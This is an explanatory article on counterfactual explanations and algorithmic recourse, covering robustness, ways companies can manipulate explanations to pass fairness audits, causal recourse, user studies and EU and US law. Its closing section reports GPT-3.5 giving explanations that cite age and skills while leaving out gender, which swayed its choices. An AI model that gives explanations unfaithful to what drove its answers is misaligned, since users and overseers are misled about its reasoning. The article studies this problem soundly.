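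### Whether an explanation survives small changes

An explanation right on the decision boundary can easily fail. Suppose the loan applicant tries to add exactly $5,000 to the balance but misses by a random amount, with a standard deviation of $500. Half the time they will fall short and be refused again. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) calls the probability of another refusal the invalidation rate. Aiming for an extra $5,822 would reduce it to 5 per cent. One method in the survey lets people choose the rate, since some may prefer a bigger risk to a bigger effort. Stricter methods require the model to accept every point within some distance of the explanation.

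The bank may also retrain its model on newer data before the applicant comes back. If the toy lender's multiplier for the balance drops from 5 to 4.8, an applicant who has made exactly the changes in the explanation will score 219,000 and be refused. Most robustness research is about this problem. The usual measure is the percentage of explanations still valid after retraining.

Some methods guarantee that an explanation will stay valid if the model changes within set limits. If the toy lender's multiplier is sure to stay between 4.8 and 5.2 and nothing else changes, the worst case is 4.8, and the applicant needs a balance of $31,250. The guaranteed explanation therefore adds $6,250 to the balance instead of $5,000, which is a 25 per cent larger change.

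In 2023, Jiang and colleagues published a method that does the same thing for neural networks, using a solver. The solver checks whether any network whose weights are within a fixed distance of the current ones would reject the proposed input. If one would, the program looks for an explanation with a higher score from the current model and checks again. The final explanation is guaranteed to stay valid after retraining that keeps the weights within that distance, but not after larger updates.

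For a linear model like the toy lender, a high enough score protects against small updates. For a neural network it may not, because the high score could be a narrow peak that retraining flattens. Some methods therefore also require high scores at neighbouring points. Several of the papers in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* describe extra distance as necessary for robustness. In one comparison of methods for neural networks, though, several robust methods often found closer explanations than methods that ignored robustness, possibly because the ordinary methods often miss the nearest change.

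A bank could also have trained several models on the same data that are equally accurate but treat some individuals differently. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci found in 2020 that the closest explanation for one model is likely to fail on another. Plausible explanations worked on the other model more often, though far from always, and they were further from the original input. If the bank can list the alternative networks, a solver can look for a change that works on all of them, but this problem is NP-complete.

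Finally, two people with nearly identical records would expect similar explanations, but the nearest change that would alter the decision can be very different for each. An applicant might be equally close to approval through a higher salary or a higher balance, so a difference of a few dollars in their record would decide which option they hear about. Leofante and Potyka showed in 2024 that traditional methods can't always keep the difference between two explanations in proportion to the difference between two people. They suggest giving each person a varied set of explanations, so that two similar applicants would each see both options.

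### Manipulating explanations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest company could use these jumps to cheat a fairness audit. The auditor runs a counterfactual search on the people the model refused and compares each group's average distance from approval. The company wants these averages to match while it secretly gives one group a much easier route to approval.

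The training has two stages. The first learns an accurate model and δ, a small fixed change to the input that is meant to make the model accept members of the favoured group when the company adds it to their records. The second adjusts the model so that ordinary searches find equally large changes for both groups, while searches that start from a record with δ added end much closer to the original record. This works because a gradient search can get stuck before it finds the nearest change, and the training makes ordinary searches get stuck far from the original record.

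Slack and colleagues tested this on data about US communities, with a model that predicts violent crime. A low-risk rating was the good outcome, and majority-black communities were the protected group. With Wachter's search method, the average distance to a low-risk rating was 35.68 for the protected group and 35.31 for other communities, so the model looked fair. Adding δ cut the distance for the other communities to 1.76, about a twentieth of what it had been. The manipulated model was right 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for an unmanipulated one. With three other search methods, including DiCE, adding δ cut the distance by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.5.

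They also tested three defences:

- Starting each search from a randomly shifted copy of the record cut the reduction to 1.2 times. The model trained to cheat this search was also less accurate, at 75.3 per cent.
- Searching over fewer of the 99 features made the manipulation less effective, with little effect on accuracy.
- Using a network with a quarter as many adjustable numbers also helped, but accuracy fell from 80 to 72 per cent, which is a price that honest companies would pay too.

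The attack assumes that the company knows which search method the auditor will use. An exact solver would defeat it on networks small enough for exact search.

Later work found easier ways to cheat. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone can make approval harder to reach for one person, a subgroup or everybody by tampering with the training data. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that a company can switch to an explanation method whose results it prefers.

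Hinns and colleagues studied the simplest trick, which is to generate many honest explanations and show only the convenient ones. The lender in the table could see that ranking explanations by number of changes would favour A, then report B and claim that it always ranks them by distance. In one test on census records, the provider ran DiCE ten times per person and avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to choose whichever changed the fewest features. An auditor with the full code and the stated rule would have found no evidence of this in the first ten cases, and evidence in only eight of the first 100.

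Auditors can't detect the cheating from quality scores either, because random variation between runs is often larger than the effect of cheating. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, banning changes to the sensitive features produced explanations with fewer changes on average. Hinns and colleagues recommend that each industry agree on methods and ranking rules, and that providers commit to their random seeds in advance. They accept that an auditor who reproduces an explanation still can't tell how many others the provider discarded.

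*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes letting the people affected query the model as many times as they need, because no procedure can produce a single explanation that is always enough to contest a decision. Alice could then have asked what the model would have decided if she were a man. But she would first have had to suspect that her gender mattered, and the paper acknowledges that people may not know what evidence to look for.

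## From an explanation to advice a person can act on

A counterfactual explanation only describes an input that the model would have accepted. An applicant who hears that a balance of $30,000 would have got them the loan may well take this as advice. But the change described in an explanation may be very hard to make, or impossible if the applicant would have to be younger.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on, such as income but not age or marital status. Their version of the search is

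min over a: cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the person's record, a is a list of changes to it, f is the model and +1 is the favourable decision. A(x) contains the changes open to this person. Race can't change, a doctorate can go from "no" to "yes" but not back, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. The cost replaces Wachter's distance. Ustun and colleagues base it on percentiles, so the cost of a change rises with the number of people the person must overtake to make it.

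For models that add up weighted features, an integer-programming solver handles this in under a tenth of a second per person and can list several options. In a made-up example, someone who was refused credit could cut their credit cards from five to three, reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

The solver can also prove that no allowed change works, in which case the lender will refuse this person for as long as it uses the model. A linear model offers recourse to everyone if people can change all its features and it doesn't give everyone the same decision. One unchangeable feature can be enough to leave some people without recourse. If a model approves only people who have all ten of its yes/no features, anyone who lacks an unchangeable one can never be approved. Ustun and colleagues show that such a model can still be the most accurate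 one possible.

### Side effects

This search still assumes that the features a person leaves alone will stay the same. Karimi and colleagues proved, for input edits in general, that this assumption is safe only when the features the person changes have no effect on other features. In that case, acting on the explanation produces exactly the record it describes, which guarantees the new decision.

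The proof follows from Pearl's three steps. When each equation simply adds the background factor on at the end, an action changes feature i from xᵢ to

- xᵢ + δᵢ, if the person acts on it directly, where δᵢ is the recommended change
- xᵢ + fᵢ(new values of its causes) − fᵢ(old values of its causes), if they don't.

If the action has no side effects, the causes of every other feature keep their old values, so the two fᵢ terms cancel and the person ends up with the record in the explanation. If there are side effects, the terms generally differ, and the person ends up with a different record, which the model might reject. The proof excludes rare cases in which a cause changes but its effect does not.

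In the loan example the side effect helped, because a raise also increased savings. Karimi and colleagues describe a hypothetical rice farm where a side effect hurts. A team wants a higher yield and mainly controls where the paddy goes. The recommended change is a higher altitude, but every 100 metres uphill lowers the temperature by about 1°C. Suppose the predicted yield rises by two points per 100 metres and falls by two points per degree lost. The model would predict a better yield for a paddy 200 metres higher at the same temperature, but a team that moves its paddy 200 metres uphill gains nothing. The team could keep the crop warm in a greenhouse, but the explanation didn't include the cost of one.

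Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest set of interventions instead of the nearest input:

min over A: cost(A; x), subject to f(x_A) = +1 and A being feasible

where x_A is the structural counterfactual, the record this person would have after the interventions A. The cost covers only what the person does, not what follows from it. On the distance scale used earlier for the loan, the $10,000 raise costs 0.67 and adding $5,000 to the balance costs 1. The raise leads to a record further from the original (1.27 units away), because the balance also grows by $3,000, but that growth takes no separate effort.

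If acting on an explanation is feasible and works, the easiest intervention never takes more effort. To measure how much effort people might save, Karimi and colleagues took 50 refused applicants from a German credit dataset. Acting on explanations took on average 39 per cent more effort than the easiest intervention with one type of model, and 65 per cent more with another. For one 32-year-old man, the explanation meant waiting six years. The easiest intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period by two months. These figures depend on linear equations that the researchers fitted to the data.

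A causal model also helps with features such as a credit score, which applicants can't set directly but may be able to raise by saving more. Without a causal model, a program has to either hold the score fixed or treat it as something the applicant can change directly.

### When nobody knows the equations

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that when an action has side effects, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, however much data they have. Their proof uses two causal models in which each person has a hidden number, drawn at random from 0 to K. A certain action sets another feature to the hidden number in one model and to K minus the hidden number in the other. Both models give the same even spread from 0 to K across a whole population, so not even a randomised experiment can tell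 them apart. But for someone whose record shows that their hidden number is 0, one model predicts a feature value of 0 and the other predicts K.

The paper offers two methods that give a good chance of success but don't guarantee it. Both need a diagram of which features affect which and assume there are no hidden common causes.

The first method still tailors its advice to the individual. It assumes that each feature is some function of its causes plus bell-curve noise. It averages over many possible functions, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. This produces a range of possible results for the person, and the method picks the action that takes the least effort while keeping the model's average score above the threshold by a chosen safety margin.

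The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations, but its advice isn't tailored to the individual. It estimates the action's average outcome among people who match the applicant on every feature the action can't affect. In the loan example, a raise affects the balance and there is nothing else to match on, so the group is the whole population. Half of them would get the loan at a salary of $90,000. The applicant would therefore be told they need a $15,000 raise, when $10,000 would be enough, because the method doesn't use the evidence that they save more than most people. Someone who saves $5,000 less than is usual for their salary would get the same advice and be refused again, since they need a salary of $100,000. For the advice to work for 95 people in 100, the recommended salary would have to be about $98,200.

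The researchers tested the methods on a simulated loan population with seven features, where they knew the true equations. These are the results for a linear lending model, with cost as a percentage of each feature's range:

| Basis of the advice | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Straight lines fitted to the data | 19% | 15.4 |
| Averaging over many functions | 100% | 18.0 |
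| Averages over similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

Following the straight-line advice took almost the same effort as following the correct advice, but it failed four times out of five. This is probably because the action that takes the least effort only just reaches the threshold, so a small error can make it fall short. The straight-line advice worked much more often with two other lending models (80 and 94 per cent of the time). In a separate test where the noise was not simply added on, the first method's success rate fell to 95 per cent, while the second's reached 100.

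### Being accepted and actually improving

A lender cares about repayment, but its model only predicts it. An applicant can therefore improve the prediction without becoming more likely to repay. For example, someone advised to open a savings account and a retirement account could open both and leave them empty.

*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) uses the example of a car insurer. The insurer can't observe how people drive, so its model predicts risk partly from whether the car is a minivan, because defensive drivers tend to own minivans. A recourse method might recommend that a reckless driver buy one, which would lower the predicted risk without changing the real risk. If many drivers did this, minivans would no longer be a sign of careful driving, and the advice would stop working once the insurer retrained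 its model.

The insurer could make its model rely less on minivans, but its predictions would probably get worse. König and colleagues prefer to keep the model unchanged and restrict the advice. They would recommend an action only if the structural counterfactual has both a favorable prediction and a favorable real outcome. For a loan, this means the applicant would get the loan and repay it. Their approach requires a causal equation for repayment and assumes that the features predict the outcome perfectly, which is unrealistic for loans.

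The looser rule allows only actions that change causes of the outcome. Applying it requires only the causal diagram, but it leads to real improvement only if the model stays accurate after people act. The model can become inaccurate if the insurer or lender doesn't observe some of the direct causes. Even so, the rule seems useful as a rough check on a list of advice. For example, it would keep advice to pay off a debt, which plausibly makes someone more likely to repay a new loan, and remove advice to open an empty account, which doesn't.

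### When many people follow the advice

Recourse can make a model less accurate even if everyone who follows the advice really improves. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, prove this for the most accurate model possible, which refuses exactly the people with less than a 50 per cent chance of repaying. The usual search for the smallest change moves people to the decision boundary, where the chance of repaying is 50 per cent and the model is least certain.

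Let M stand for the event that the model refuses someone who then gets advice and follows it. If the advice makes people as likely to repay as others with the same new record, then

new error rate = old error rate + ½ P(M) − P(M and would have repaid without the change)

If the advice changes only their records, the ½ P(M) becomes P(M and would have defaulted).

If a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10 per cent chance of repaying, it makes about 10 mistakes, because about 10 would have repaid. If all 100 then change just enough to be accepted, and the changes raise their chance of repaying to 50 per cent, the lender makes about 50 mistakes, because about 50 will default. If the changes get them accepted without making them more likely to repay, it makes about 90.

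Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is "not reliably beneficial" and needs rethinking. Their case is strong when people don't improve, but weaker when they do. If a lender's best cut-off is an even chance of repayment, the lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default. It would therefore break even on the 100 loans to people who improved, and 50 of those people would get a loan and repay it. The other 50 would default, which could leave them worse off than if they had been refused.

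If the advice instead took people well inside the accepted region, to a point where 90 per cent repay, the lender would again make 10 mistakes, but the applicants would have to do more. Fokkema and colleagues point out that methods designed to give realistic or robust explanations don't take the probability of repayment into account, so any that avoid the problem do so by chance.

A lender that expects people to follow its advice might also change its model in advance. *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023) finds that if following the advice doesn't make people more likely to repay, the lender's best response is to raise its requirements enough to cancel out the effect of the advice. The same people then get loans as before, but some who would have qualified immediately have to take extra steps. If people do become more likely to repay, adjusting the model reduces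 errors, and this is the only case in which the paper finds an advantage to recourse. In a large majority of its experiments on simulated and real data, the error rate went up when recourse was offered. The paper adds that explanations can still give useful insight into a model when nobody needs to act on them.

### Unequal recourse

Two groups can have the same approval rate even though refused applicants in one group need a much larger improvement to be approved. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which both groups have the same average income, but incomes are twice as spread out in one group. The lender approves everyone above that average, which is half of each group. If the standard deviations are $10,000 and $20,000, refused people in the first group are about $8,000 short on average, and those in the second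 about $16,000.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues give two definitions of fair recourse, both based on the intervention in a causal model that takes the least effort. At the group level, the average effort required of people who were refused must be the same in every group. At the individual level, each person must face the same effort as they would have if they had belonged to another group. Neither equal group averages nor counterfactual fairness guarantees fairness at the individual level. In the income example, changing someone's group would double or halve their shortfall but leave the lender's decision the same.

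A lender can achieve individual fairness by using only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, provided that both groups can take the same actions with the same effort. This may greatly reduce accuracy, which fell from 86.5 to 65.5 per cent in one simulation. Replacing the affected features with people's background factors brought accuracy back to 86.5 per cent, but the simulation supplied the true factors, which a real lender would have to infer.

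The researchers studied a model that predicts high income from US census data without using sex, age or nationality. They compared each person's recourse cost with what it would have been if the person had belonged to another group, and found an average difference of 24.3. The largest difference was 61.5, for an older woman from outside the US who worked 25 hours a week. Her lowest-cost option was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. If she had been an American man in the same age group, a professional degree and a private-sector job would have been enough, at a cost of 5.5. The scale counts an extra hour of work per week about the same as one step up in education, so the size of the gap means little. But those changes would have been her lowest-cost option too if they had been enough, which suggests that the inequality is real if the causal model is right.

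Someone other than the lender can address unequal recourse. In the income example, only a model that approves everybody or nobody makes recourse equal, so von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest subsidies instead. If everyone in the more spread-out group who is over $15,000 short receives $15,000, that group's average shortfall drops from about $16,000 to $9,200, and no lending decision changes.

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, build fairness into the search for explanations. They train a program by trial and error to produce a list of up to five changes for a whole population. The program's reward rises with the share of people who can get their decision reversed, and falls with the gap between groups and the size of the changes. "Equal effectiveness" means the list works for similar shares of both groups, either when each person picks the best change for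 them or when everyone makes the same change. "Equal choice" means both groups have the same number of changes that work for at least 60 per cent of their members.

The table shows the percentage of each of the two groups that could reverse the decision.

| Requirement | Alzheimer's diagnosis, by gender | High income, by race | Criminal-justice risk score, by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness, own pick | 87 and 83 | 100 and 100 | 98 and 94 |
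| Equal effectiveness, same change for all | 76 and 79 | 100 and 100 | 98 and 94 |
| Equal choice | 61.6 and 61.1 | 97.5 and 98.5 | 98 and 92 |
| Own pick plus equal choice | 85 and 86 | 99 and 100 | 98 and 92 |

The researchers also made separate lists for clusters of similar people. This often raised success rates but also produced the largest gap, 11.1 percentage points. Both groups had the same number of options in every equal-choice test, and the changes were about equally large for both.

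These are good results for fairness in reversing a model's output, but they don't show that the advice would help anybody. The method has no causal model and uses the distance between records to measure how hard a change would be. For the Alzheimer's data, the program could change scores on tests of memory and daily functioning, which are signs of the disease, not causes. For the risk scores, it could change a person's age at their latest arrest.

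### Explanation hacking

Restricting advice to things people can change can hide a model's use of race or gender. Bob, the lender, deliberately hid from Alice that her gender mattered, but an honest lender who uses a recourse method could hide the same thing without noticing.

The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that the demand for feasible, actionable explanations leads to "explanation hacking", and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. König and colleagues had already suggested what may be the best answer, which is to separate advice from audit. Someone contesting a decision needs an explanation that is as faithful to the model as possible, including any ways to game it, while someone who wants a different decision next time needs selective advice that takes their circumstances into account. Ustun and colleagues similarly say that the actions they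 recommend don't reflect the main reasons for a prediction.

If so, the mistake is to present advice as though it explained the decision. But this answers the objection only if applicants get both the advice and the audit explanation, and König and colleagues would provide the explanation on request. An applicant who receives only the advice still doesn't know whether their race or gender counted against them.

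## What the explanations do for people, and what the law requires

Wachter and colleagues gave counterfactual explanations three aims: to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better one next time. Only experiments with people can show whether the explanations achieve these aims, and there have been few. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites a survey by Keane and colleagues of more than 100 methods for generating these explanations, which found that researchers had tested only 21 per cent of them on users, often in limited ways.

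### Understanding a decision

The evidence on understanding is mixed. Among the studies that Upadhyay and colleagues review, Warren and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations helped people predict an AI system's decisions better than no explanation did, but no better than causal explanations. Celar and Byrne (2023) used the same task and found that people made more accurate decisions of their own after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. Wang and Yin compared counterfactuals with feature-based explanations, which indicate how much each input contributed to the output. They found that feature-based explanations improved people's understanding of a model that predicted whether offenders would reoffend, but found no such effect for a model that predicted types of forest cover, a subject few people know.

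Studies also differ on how counterfactual explanations affect people's reliance on AI. Lee and Chew asked clinicians and laypeople to assess a physical condition with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. People followed its wrong assessments less often with counterfactual explanations than with feature-based ones. But when Yacoby and colleagues gave judges counterfactual explanations of risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, the judges at first misread the explanations and ended up ignoring them.

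The judges and clinicians used a system's output to make their own decisions. A rejected loan applicant is in a different position, because the bank has already made the decision and may not want to reveal much about how.

### Contesting a decision

None of those studies asked people to contest anything, so there is much less evidence on the second aim, but we can work out some cases where a counterfactual explanation would help. If a bank tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and the applicant already earns £50,000, the bank's record of their income must be wrong. An applicant also has an obvious reason to complain if the bank tells them that the decision would have been different had they been of another race or sex.

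An explanation does little to help people find a mistake in a field it doesn't mention. Suppose the toy lender has recorded a balance of $25,000 for the applicant who earns $75,000, but the true balance is $31,000. The correct sum is 230,000, so the lender should have approved the loan. If the lender tells the applicant only that a salary of $100,000 would have been enough, the applicant has no reason to suspect an error in the balance.

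### Changing the next decision

Upadhyay and colleagues tested the third aim directly, in what they describe as the first user study of whether counterfactuals are the best format for it. They recruited people online to play college career counsellors. In each task, an employer had rejected a student for an internship. The participant saw the student's ratings in four skills, from zero to five stars, and an explanation of the rejection. The participant then chose up to four courses from a timetable covering the next three semesters, and each course added one star to one skill.

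Participants had to plan how each student could reapply successfully and as soon as possible, because the students were struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out. A successful plan earned the participant a bonus of 10 cents if it took one semester, 5 cents if it took two and 1 cent if it took three, though no plan could succeed in fewer than two.

The employer's model multiplied the four ratings by 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, added the results and compared the total with a threshold. Participants could see the timetable and the student's rent, but neither the model nor the program that produced the explanations had this information. The timetable represented the many things in a person's life that are missing from a lender's data.

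In the first experiment, each explanation was either a counterfactual or a reason list. The counterfactual showed the ratings of the nearest résumé that the model would have accepted, which the researchers found by searching all 1,296 possible résumés. The reason list named the three most important skills in order, with no numbers. In half the tasks, the timetable fitted the explanation, so following the counterfactual took two semesters. In the other half, the timetable conflicted with the explanation. Following the counterfactual then took three semesters, and the college didn't teach the top skill on the list in the first semester. Seven combinations of courses would still get the student accepted, but only one of them took two semesters.

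The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart showing how much each skill counted, and the third replaced it with two counterfactuals side by side. In the table, the reason list always comes second, and the semester figures are averages for accepted plans. The numbers in brackets are effect sizes, for which 0.1 is usually considered small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Differences with an effect size below 0.2 were not statistically significant.

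| Compared with the reason list | People | Plans accepted | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% and 77.2% (0.06) | 2.00 and 2.08 (0.38) | 2.90 and 2.47 (0.61) |
| Bar chart | 100 | 81.0% and 79.2% (0.13) | 2.09 and 2.06 (0.08) | 2.62 and 2.52 (0.27) |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% and 72.3% (0.51) | 2.00 and 2.01 (0.10) | 2.95 and 2.36 (0.75) |

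The single counterfactual didn't get more students accepted, although the researchers had expected it to. When the timetable conflicted, it led to longer plans. Every accepted plan took two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about 90 per cent took three, compared with about 47 per cent for the reason list.

The participants' comments suggest why. Most people with a counterfactual simply chose the courses it implied. People with a list more often considered both the skills' ranking and when the college taught them, and if it taught the top skill too late, many chose more courses in the second skill. People with the bar chart had more information than people with the list but made slightly slower plans, apparently because some saw a long bar for the top skill and decided to wait for it.

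Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate a lot, but people still tended to follow one or the other. In the third experiment, the researchers added a timetable that suited only one. Participants usually picked the one that fitted, and their plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for the list (an effect size of 0.44). When neither fitted, some felt they had to accept a delay, although a faster plan existed.

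In each experiment, about three-quarters of the participants preferred the other format to the reason list. Those who preferred counterfactuals liked having exact numbers to aim for. Some who preferred the list said it left them more choice.

These results don't show that lists are better overall. The averages leave out anyone who had no accepted plan with one of the two formats, which was 18 people in the first experiment and 23 in the third when the timetable conflicted. In the third experiment, fewer students were also accepted when they used the list. Assuming the overall acceptance rates held when the timetable conflicted, the list was the better choice only if a three-semester success was worth less than about 73 per cent of a two-semester one. The bonus for a three-semester success was 20 per cent of the bonus for a two-semester one. A student who could afford another semester's rent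 might reasonably prefer the two counterfactuals.

The participants were also advising invented students, and the model was very simple. The reason list ranked the skills by their weight in the model, which revealed part of the employer's general rule. A list for a more complicated model might be less useful. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that their positive findings may not carry over to other settings. They argue that the negative finding still matters because it proves that counterfactuals can fail in this way, and because real applicants have more circumstances that no model records. That is fair, but we can infer little about real loans from the size of the effect, since the researchers deliberately built the conflict into the timetable.

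### The hidden assumptions

The experiments grew out of a 2020 paper by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan on the assumptions hidden in counterfactual explanations. One is that people can change each feature separately, an assumption that the causal methods of recourse try to correct. Another is that the model will stay the same until the person reapplies. A third is that if raising a feature helps, raising it further never hurts. Someone who hears that £45,000 would have been enough will assume that £60,000 would be too, but a complicated model could accept the first income and refuse the second. The explanations also assume a yes-or-no decision, whereas many lenders set an interest rate as well.

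Upadhyay and colleagues tested the assumption that the data show how hard a change would be. In their example, a loan applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that earning $10,000 more would get them the loan, but childcare prevents them from taking extra shifts. The applicant might easily use less of their credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card. If that would also get them the loan, a list of reasons that included credit use might help them find this option, while the single counterfactual would not.

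One remedy is to ask people what they can change. GAM Coach, a tool by Wang and colleagues, lets applicants say how hard each change would be and what range of values they could accept, then looks for plans that fit. People who tried it preferred these plans to the standard ones. But that study mainly measured opinions, and in the internship experiments, opinions predicted results poorly.

Another remedy is to give people more counterfactuals, but lenders may resist this because each one reveals more of the model. In the toy example, two are enough to reveal the whole rule. The applicant learns that either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 would have been just enough. An extra $25,000 of salary therefore counts the same as an extra $5,000 in the bank, and anyone who guesses that the rule is a weighted sum can work out the multiplier of five and the threshold of 225,000. People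 can reconstruct models with more features in the same way, but they need more explanations.

### European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

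In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. They proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations anyway, for every automated decision. The EU's highest court has since found that the right exists.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled this explanation inadequate, but the company added nothing, and a Vienna court asked for guidance on what the company had to disclose.

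In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

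The judges then came close to endorsing counterfactuals. They said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". A company can work this out by changing the data it enters into its system, so it can comply without a causal model of its customers' lives.

However, a single counterfactual probably wouldn't satisfy the GDPR by itself. The person must be able to understand which data the company used, and a counterfactual includes only the data it changes. If the toy lender tells an applicant only that a balance of $30,000 would have been enough, the applicant doesn't learn that salary counted. A list of the data used, a plain description of how they affect the score, and several counterfactuals would be much more likely to satisfy the law. The counterfactuals would also have to come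 from the model that made the decision. The Vienna court saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet had told CK did not match the assessment behind the refusal, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company would have to explain any such difference.

A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The judgment rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A separate part of Article 15 entitles people to see their own data, so they can check it for mistakes like the wrong bank balance.

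### The EU's AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions that are solely automated. The AI Act's *Article 86* extends to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a system's output, which can include those where an employee has the final say. It covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness or screening job applicants. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

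A counterfactual explanation could cover part of this, because it might show which facts mattered to the score, but it wouldn't describe the system's role in the decision. If a loan officer reads the score and then decides, rerunning the model with different facts shows how the score would have changed, but not whether the officer would have decided differently. The organisation would also have to explain how the officer used the score and what else they considered.

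Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but people may not be able to use it for some time. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Under the same amendments, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that keeps using an older system unchanged may therefore never have to give explanations under Article 86, though it would still have to follow the GDPR. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

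### Credit refusals in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for rejecting an application, whether or not they use a computer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant scored too low or failed to meet its internal standards. The regulation's official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also says that a lender with a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason.

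A notice based on the nearest counterfactual can break that last rule. One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. Suppose people who only just qualify with the toy lender have an average salary of $90,000 and balance of $27,000. The applicant with $75,000 and $25,000 is 15,000 points behind on salary and 10,000 behind on balance, because each dollar of balance counts for five points. Salary is therefore the main reason for the refusal, yet the nearest counterfactual changes only the balance. A notice that said only "you would have got the loan with $30,000 in the bank" would omit the most important reason.

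A counterfactual explanation meets the American requirement only if it also identifies all the principal reasons, but a list of reasons can meet the requirement without telling the applicant much. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how long would have been enough. The lender also doesn't have to rank the reasons, although the lists in the internship experiments were ranked. A lender could put a ranked list and one or two counterfactuals in the same letter, but Upadhyay and colleagues did not test that combination.

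## Testing why a language model gave its answer

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will explain its answer when asked, and the explanation usually sounds sensible. But the model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, so a convincing explanation may not describe what influenced the answer. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives did influence the answer.

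In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of a model whose explanations left out a factor that influenced its answers. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good qualities. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. They then swapped the two genders and changed nothing else. The model now chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. None of its explanations, before or after the swap, mentioned gender.

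This is an input edit, but making one is harder here, because text is much less convenient than a table of salaries and balances.

### Editing a prompt

A program can change a balance in a record from 25,000 to 30,000 and leave the record valid. But if it changes "man" to "woman" in a paragraph, it may leave a "he" further on, and the model being tested might react to that mistake instead of the change in meaning. Some early tests inserted random words, which often produced text that nobody would write. Researchers now commonly use a second language model to write the edited version.

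A fluent edit can still change several things at once. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the user's request. With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. The new wording removes the hint of addiction, but it is also more cheerful and less slangy, so this edit alone can't show which difference mattered.

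Language models also usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness. Results also vary between batches of runs. If a model gives a certain answer half the time, a batch of 30 runs will contain between 10 and 20 of those answers about 19 times in 20.

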